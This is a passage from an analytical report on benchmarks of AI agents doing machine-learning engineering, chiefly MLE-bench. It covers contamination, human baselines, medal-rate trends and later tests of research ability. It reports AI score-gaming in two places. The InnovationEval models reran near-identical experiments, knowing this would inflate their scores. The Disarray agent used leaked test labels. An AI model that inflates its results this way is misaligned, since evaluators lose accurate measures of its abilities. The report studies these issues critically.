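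For the second test, the researchers rewrote all 75 descriptions to disguise where they came from, removing the competition's name and every mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o in AIDE won medals in 8.4 ± 1.0% of attempts with the disguised descriptions and 8.5 ± 0.6% with the originals. The standard error of the difference is √(1.0² + 0.6²) = 1.2 points, so the disguise could have lowered the medal rate by about two points, or about a quarter of the original rate.

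The rewritten description of the chemistry contest keeps the original file names, the scalar_coupling_constant column and the same example row numbers, so a model that had seen the contest in training could probably still recognise it. Models may also have seen the data itself. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model (the version before it was trained to follow instructions) could continue the Titanic dataset for several rows when given the first few.

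These results make it unlikely that GPT-4o won most of its medals through simple recall. They are much weaker evidence about later models. GPT-4o won so few medals that it may often have been unable to carry out a winning idea even if it recalled one, and a stronger model could benefit more from the same recall. More solutions have also been available for training later models. The LoongFlow team, for example, published the programs that its agent used to win medals on MLE-bench.

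Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in public software projects. About 18 months after the benchmark's release, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described it as increasingly contaminated and recommended a different one.

Newer competitions are a cleaner test. In the original MLE-bench experiments, agents won medals in competitions that ended between 2013 and 2022 but struggled with later ones. On Kompete-bench, KompeteAI beat an average of 47.6% of human entrants in the 15 older competitions and 14.0% in the 11 from 2024 and 2025. For AIDE, the averages were 32.5% and 3.1%.

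Either contamination or harder competitions would produce this pattern, and failed submissions explain part of the drop. KompeteAI produced no valid file in four of the 11 newer competitions, compared with one of the 15 older ones. Without those competitions, its average falls from 51% to 22%. That gap is still large, and a further experiment is needed to divide it between contamination, harder tasks and stronger human opponents.

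Pinchuk's TML-bench avoids contamination most thoroughly, because it uses competitions that began after the models' training data ended, the earliest in late October 2025. But it doesn't score agents against human results, so it can't show how much contamination raises a score on a human leaderboard. *CoMind* reports tests of its agent in eight Kaggle competitions that were still running. This avoids contamination from final solutions, which don't exist yet, and scores the agent on the same rows as the humans.

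When contamination occurs, it raises scores, and it probably affects medal rates most because people mainly publish and discuss winning solutions. A model that has memorized those solutions has a better chance of reaching the top of the leaderboard.

### Time, tools and advice

The working conditions differed in several ways. The third column describes MLE-bench's standard run, which many developers change.

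| | Human entrants | Agent | Effect on the agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and libraries | Those of the time | Today's | Raises it |
| Time | Often weeks or months | 24 hours | Lowers it |
| Feedback | Public scores, about five a day | Only whether the file is valid | Lowers it |
| Final submissions | Usually two, of which the better counts | One | Lowers it slightly |
| Advice | Forum and shared notebooks | No access to others' solutions | Lowers it |
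| Hardware | A free 16 GB processor from Kaggle, or their own | One 24 GB processor | Unclear |

Newer methods are the agent's main advantage, and in old competitions they can outweigh everything else. DataMaster's first solution scored far above the gold threshold in the contest on insulting comments, which took place years before pretrained language models became standard tools. A present-day engineer with the same tools would probably beat the 2012-era leaderboard easily too, so the gold medal is weak evidence of how the agent compares with such an engineer.

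Chan and colleagues respond to the problem of hindsight by rating how complex each competition would be for an engineer working today. Readers can use these ratings to see which medals are likely to be easy, but the medal thresholds still come from the original entrants' results. Hindsight affects uncapped distance-based scores most, because they keep rising past the gold threshold.

The shorter deadline puts the agent at a disadvantage, though a day of computer time isn't equivalent to a day of human work. A person with a job may spend only a few evenings on a contest that lasts three months. GPT-4o improved only slightly when given 100 hours, which suggests that time wasn't its main limitation. Later agents seem to use extra time better.

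Having two final submissions helps the humans a little. If a team picks two equally good models whose scores have independent chance errors, the higher score will on average be 0.56 standard errors above the models' true level. Most teams' two models make similar mistakes, so the advantage is usually smaller. It matters mainly on crowded leaderboards, where a small improvement can decide a medal.

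The benefit of advice from other entrants is harder to measure. A rough estimate comes from KompeteAI, an agent that can search Kaggle notebooks and research papers for ideas, although its developers block solutions to the competition it is attempting. Without this search, the share of humans it beat fell from 47.6% to 45.0% in the older competitions and from 14.0% to 11.6% in the newer ones. Both losses are about 2.5 percentage points, but in the newer competitions that is a sixth of the agent's score. Kulibaba and colleagues add that people in recent contests also use outside datasets and synthetic data, which the agents in their study mostly lacked.

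Hardware varies too much to say in general whether agents and human entrants are comparable. Entries on MLE-bench's leaderboard have used anything from one older V100 GPU to two much faster H100s, and Kaggle's leaderboards don't show what hardware each human team used. Faster hardware raises the score of an agent that can use it, especially in image and audio competitions with large datasets.

### Who the humans are

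A Kaggle leaderboard includes experts who worked for months, students who uploaded one file, and people who copied a public notebook and changed a setting. It isn't a sample of machine-learning engineers. If a share c of the entrants are casual, and the agent beats a share p_casual of them and a share p_serious of the others, its percentile (as a fraction) is

p = c × p_casual + (1 − c) × p_serious

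If half the entrants are casual and the agent beats 95% of those casual entrants, a percentile of 60 means it beats (0.60 − 0.5 × 0.95)/0.5 = 25% of the serious entrants. If 80% of the field were casual, an agent could beat 60% of all entrants without beating any serious ones.

Nobody knows the real shares, but there is good evidence that the middle of a leaderboard is a modest standard. In Tan and colleagues' 16 competitions, AutoGluon beat more than half of the human teams on average, using a preset configuration and no language model. Many working engineers could presumably do at least as well by running AutoGluon themselves.

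Copying may also explain some unusual clusters of scores. In the December 2021 Tabular Playground contest, the silver limit (rank 59) and the bronze limit (rank 118) both have a score of 0.95658, so the 60 teams from rank 59 to rank 118 had the same score to five decimal places. Shared notebooks would produce this, but so could a limit on how well any model can predict from the data. An agent that scores just above this cluster overtakes all 60 teams but may have beaten only a few independent solutions.

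The top human scores can be unrealistically good. In the dog-breed contest, the gold threshold is a log loss of 0.0005, so a model at that threshold gave the correct breed a geometric mean probability of about 99.95%. In the leaf contest, the threshold is 0.00000. Such near-perfect scores suggest that some entrants had found the test answers elsewhere. In that case, an agent that doesn't do the same will miss gold however good its model is.

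Casual entrants raise agents' percentiles and above-median rates the most, while entrants with suspiciously good scores lower agents' gold rates. Both groups affect the bronze and silver thresholds. Extra casual teams make medals easier to win because large competitions award more medals when more teams enter.

The choice of competitions also changes which humans the agents are compared with. Weco AI reported that AIDE beat more than half of human competitors on its set of Kaggle tasks. Chan and colleagues found that the best models available at the time would have beaten the median human in only about 10% of MLE-bench attempts. The two figures measure different things, since an agent can average above the 50th percentile without beating the median every time, but the gap is too large for this to fully explain it. Chan and colleagues attribute the gap to their choice of harder competitions.

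A direct comparison with skilled engineers would give a known group of people the same data, computer and deadline as the agent. Weco's tests include a comparison that is a little closer to this than a leaderboard. Tan and colleagues report that a person working with ChatGPT beat 41.17% of the human teams on Weco's tasks, while AIDE using GPT-4 Turbo beat 51.38%. The agent therefore did better than one assisted person, whose skill and effort may be quite unlike those of an experienced Kaggle competitor.

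## What agents have scored and what the scores are used to argue

In October 2024, the best agent won medals in about 17% of its attempts at MLE-bench's 75 competitions. By February 2026, the figure was above 60%. Researchers cite such scores as evidence of how much machine-learning research AI can do without people, although models, scaffolds and hardware all changed over that period.

### Medal rates since 2024

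MLE-bench's public leaderboard gives a medal rate for each complexity level. These entries were at or near the top on their dates, and all figures are percentages:

| Date | Agent | Language model | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 |
| Sep 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 68.2 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 35.1 |
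| Oct 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 43.6 |
| Dec 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8 | 57.9 | 40.0 | 59.6 |
| Feb 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 61.3 |
| Feb 2026 | Disarray (known leakage) | Four models | 90.9 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 77.8 |

The leaderboard's 17.1% for o1-preview differs slightly from the 16.9% in the original paper.

Agents improved first on the easy competitions. In September 2025, R&D-Agent won medals in 68% of low-complexity attempts but only 21% of medium-complexity ones. Less than five months later, MLEvolve's medal rate was 12 percentage points higher on low-complexity competitions and 37 points higher on medium-complexity ones. MLE-bench Lite consists of the low-complexity competitions, so a developer who followed only Lite would have missed most of that improvement.

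Disarray combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its developers reported that it used leaked test labels. If it benefited only in the four competitions whose files contain the answers, its medal rate without that help would still be at least 72%. The benefit could be larger if it saw test scores during its search.

Since submissions paused in April 2026, results have come mainly from papers and developers' announcements. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports 70.2%, and *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 76.0% in twice the standard time. In May, the developers of an open-source agent announced 20 medals out of 22 (90.9%) on Lite (Orze, 2026). They give a standard error of 0.00, but one can't be calculated from a single run. Disarray also won 20 medals in each run, so Lite can do little to distinguish the strongest agents.

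### Model, scaffold and search

A higher medal rate can come from a better language model, a better scaffold, or more time and hardware. Most new leaderboard entries change several of these at once, but a few comparisons hold most of them fixed.

The scaffold alone can make a large difference to an agent's medal rate. With GPT-4o, Chan and colleagues got a rate of 0.8% from MLAB, 4.4% from OpenHands and 8.7% from AIDE. Famou-Agent's developers raised its rate from 43.6% to 59.6% in 11 weeks while still using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

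The model can also change the medal rate. In AIDE, the rate ranged from 3.0% with Llama 3.1 405B to 16.9% with o1-preview. In a later comparison on the high-complexity competitions, *MARS* reports that replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro in AIRA-dojo raised the rate from 20.0% to 31.1%. Time matters too. PiEvolve, another agent, won medals in 52.0% of attempts with 12 hours and 61.3% with 24.

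Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) made the most careful attempt to separate these effects, in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. They built AIRA-dojo, a software environment for running agents, and divided the agent into operators and a search policy. The operators are the instructions that tell the language model how to draft, debug or improve a program. The search policy decides which program to work on next.

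AIDE's rule of improving the best program so far is a greedy search policy. Toledo and colleagues compared it with an evolutionary policy, which keeps a population of programs and sometimes combines two of them, and with Monte Carlo tree search, which also explores neglected branches. Starting at the root of the tree, the tree search repeatedly moves to the child v with the highest value of

Q(v) + c√(ln N(u)/(N(v) + ε))

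Q(v) is the average validation score found on that branch, N(v) is the number of visits to v, and N(u) is the number of visits to its parent. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A branch with few visits gets a larger bonus, so the search sometimes tries it even if its scores are lower.

They also wrote new operators that prompt the model for simple programs at first and more complex ones later, show it only the most relevant earlier attempts, and encourage it to reason before writing code.

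The table gives the medal rates on Lite:

| Change | Language model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run AIDE in AIRA-dojo | o1-preview | 35.2% | 45.9% |
| Replace AIDE's operators | DeepSeek-R1 | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Replace greedy search with tree search | DeepSeek-R1 | 45.5% | 47.7% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 39.6% to 47.7%, combines the last two changes, and most of it came from the operators. The paper gives AIDE's starting rate as both 39.6% and 39.8%. Tree search added 2.2 percentage points, or about half a competition out of 22. Neither new policy helped when the agent kept AIDE's operators.

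Moving AIDE to the new environment had the largest effect, but the move also gave the agent an H200, a much faster graphics processor than MLE-bench's standard A10, and let it install whatever packages it needed. When Toledo and colleagues later reran their best agents in an updated version of AIRA-dojo, the rate rose again, to 55%. Much of a new agent's lead over an old leaderboard entry may therefore come from the machine and software it ran on.

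Medal rates also depend on which program the agent submits. As AIDE worked, its validation scores kept improving while its test performance levelled off. Choosing the final program by test score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points. Counting the best of the top three programs by validation score added about 10 points. Kaggle teams usually have two final submissions, so MLE-bench's limit of one may lower agents' medal rates by several points.

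Letting the test score guide the whole search as well would have added between 9.4 points (for tree search) and 16.6 points (for AIDE). Disarray led MLEvolve by 16 points, so if Disarray had access to test scores, that could explain much of its lead. But these estimates come from weaker agents, which had more room to improve.

Developers now also train models for this work, so the model and scaffold are becoming harder to separate. *MLExpert* notes that most of these projects train the model for single steps or for one part of a process that an outside program still organises.

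### Medical-imaging competitions

If medal rates measured general skill at machine learning, agents should also do well in competitions outside Kaggle. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) tested this with 20 tasks from 10 competitions on Grand Challenge, a website for medical-imaging contests. The tasks, prepared the same way as those in MLE-bench, include outlining stroke damage in brain scans and finding abnormal teeth in X-rays.

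Three agents attempted each task with GPT-5, an H100 graphics processor and 24 hours. Their mean percentiles were 12.2 for R&D-Agent, 9.1 for AIDE and 4.5 for ML-Master. Of the 60 attempts, 32 scored at the 0th percentile and another three produced no valid result. On MLE-bench, R&D-Agent with GPT-5 had won medals in 35% of attempts.

The 0th percentile sounds worse than it is, because Kenia and colleagues compare agents with at most the top 10 human entrants. With n humans on the list, the formula is

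percentile = 100 × (1 − (rank − 1)/n)

An agent ranked below all ten entrants gets 0, even if it beat the other 190 in a full field of 200 and would have a percentile of 95 on the usual measure.

The raw scores show that most of the failures were real anyway. The stroke task uses the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the predicted region overlaps the true one:

Dice = 2 × (shared area)/(predicted area + true area)

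The metric runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The human reference score is 0.79, while the agents scored 0.04, 0.00 and 0.02.

Some percentiles are misleading in the other direction. In a task on mapping blood vessels in the brain, R&D-Agent had a Dice coefficient of 0.50 and a percentile of 0, while AIDE had a coefficient of 0.01 and a percentile of 10. This is possible because the percentile is an average of the agent's ranks on several metrics.

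Kenia and colleagues also tried other language models on four tasks and concluded that the choice of model was secondary, but their stroke results suggest that it mattered more. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5, ML-Master's Dice coefficient rose from 0.00 to 0.65, most of the way to the human reference. Its percentile rose only to 25 because the top human scores were still higher.

The agents struggled most with three-dimensional scans and very large images, which need specialised software and careful preparation. They typically used only 10–20% of the GPU's memory. R&D-Agent came close to the best human score, 2.66 against 2.74, on a task that involved judging the quality of CT scans. This was the only task where the submission consisted entirely of a CSV file, the format used in MLE-bench.

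Results on MLE-bench's own medical competitions followed a similar pattern. All three agents came close to or beat the human reference in detecting cancer in small tissue images. In the kidney-imaging contest, no agent scored a Dice coefficient above 0.13, compared with 0.95 for the human reference, even though MLE-bench's files for that contest reveal the answers.

Kenia and colleagues then gave the agents the first-place teams' written reports for ten of these competitions. Scores improved in 9 of the 30 pairings of agent and competition, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in 5, with failed runs counted as the worst result. Knowing the winning method evidently wasn't enough to raise scores reliably, which also makes it less likely that agents of that generation gained much from remembering winning solutions to hard imaging problems.

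A Kaggle medal rate is therefore a poor guide to how well agents perform in fields with very different data and software. But the result is a year old, and medal rates on MLE-bench's harder competitions have risen considerably since GPT-5.

### Use in AI safety

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that describe which capabilities would require stronger precautions. One concern is that AI could automate AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that agents able to improve their own training code could advance capabilities faster than people can learn to secure and control the resulting models.

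The MLE-bench paper proposes that the benchmark could help assess "model autonomy" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, autonomous capabilities in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and machine-learning research and development in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI later used 30 of the benchmark's competitions in its system card for GPT-5.

Chan and colleagues did not propose a medal rate at which a developer should take stronger precautions. Choosing one would be difficult because the same model can score several times as high in one scaffold as in another. A developer that tests a model in a weak scaffold could underestimate what the model can do.

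*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. AI companies hold much of the other useful evidence and release it voluntarily and unevenly.

### From medals to research ability

In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that a model that can solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. They argued that the benchmark tests skills researchers use every day, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and finding out why a model performs badly. They also pointed out that Kaggle requires five gold medals for its Grandmaster title and that o1-preview averaged seven on MLE-bench, but cautioned that the conditions weren't quite the same.

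The main objection to treating these scores as evidence of broader ability is that a competition supplies the problem, clean data and a metric. Chan and colleagues partly accept this. Medal rates are now above 60%, so agents arguably solve a large fraction of MLE-bench, and newer experiments can test whether they also have that broader ability.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe one such test, InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI. They asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new method for training language models, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They compared the results with SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

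On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. It also slowed training. The share fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and excluded improvements outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and benefited from the luckiest results, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores.

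Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also fell short of its results, so carrying out the idea was difficult too. InnovationEval has covered only one innovation so far, and a model that fails to match one good paper could still produce useful research elsewhere.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer two questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents misjudged what counts as publishable work and persisted with approaches that had failed. These are only two cases, but they fit the objection that medals measure engineering better than they measure research.

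*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports a more favourable result for AI. Sherburn, who also worked on MLE-bench, uses eight open-ended research tasks to measure how well a model chooses experiments and interprets their results. The model being tested decides what to try, while a separate coding agent writes and runs the code. This agent is the same for every model, so differences in coding ability don't affect the comparison. A run ends after 40 hours on an H100 or 120 hours of real time.

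The main measure is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = (expert's compute)/(model's compute needed to reach the same score)

The reference is the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, with at least two experts per task. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1. The model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

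The best models have doubled in ability about every 3.0 months since December 2025 when measured by compute multiplier, compared with every 14 months before that. The doubling time is 14.6 months when measured by final normalised performance, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because a model can reach a given score much sooner without finishing much higher.

TasteVal gives every model a fixed problem, so it doesn't test how well models choose what to study. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines that choice by having models write research proposals from literature available in 2025, then comparing the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, models matched researchers' broad directions but were much worse at anticipating their concrete approaches. Matching published work is an imperfect standard, because an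 original proposal could be good even if nobody pursued it.

These experiments support part of Chan and colleagues' prediction. Agents can do much of the engineering in open-ended projects, and the best model can design experiments efficiently when given a problem. There is much weaker evidence that agents can choose good problems and invent new methods.

### A search ranker at Meta

Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, used agents to improve a model at Meta that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap a search bar. The system, which handles more than a billion requests a day, offers a different test because improvements have to work for real users.

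In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ideas, chose about seven changes and wrote the code for each. The system then trained all the modified models in parallel, along with a probe run that measured how much results varied by chance. It accepted a change only if the score beat the probe's by at least 0.0005. The score, for which lower is better, was

0.3 × (click error) + 0.7 × (downstream error)

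where both errors are forms of log loss, and "downstream" refers to what users do after clicking.

Over 31 days, the agents completed 1,097 candidate experiments and accepted 325, or 29.6%. Like an overcome rate, this acceptance rate is a poor measure of the size of the improvement. The combined error fell from 0.6611 to 0.6388, or about 3.4%. If the gains from all 325 changes had added up, the error would have fallen by at least 0.16, about seven times as much. Many accepted changes must therefore have overlapped, been left out of later versions or benefited from luck.

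The team then tested the final model on live traffic, giving some users the old ranker and others the new one. Search volume was 0.23% higher with the new ranker (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.38%). This is stronger evidence of practical value than a medal, because the improvement held up with new users after the agents had finished their search. The team had never tried several of the changes, though they came from existing research.

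The campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours, roughly what 200 full runs of MLE-bench would use at the standard time limit. Li and colleagues credit much of the success to the design of the program around the model. They concede that they tested only one model, so the experiment can't show whether the model or the program's design mattered more.

People still did some of the work that a Kaggle organiser would normally do. An earlier version of the agents had optimised a click-prediction metric, but its improvements did not reliably carry over to real use. Engineers found that the metric rewarded results that were easy to predict, and replaced it. They also suggested ideas when progress stalled and, after eight failed attempts in a row to tune the optimiser, told the agents to work on the model's architecture instead.

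The improved metric still did not include speed, so the agents had no reason to avoid a ranker that made the search page slower to appear. The new ranker did slow it, and engineers had to decide whether the extra searches were worth the delay.
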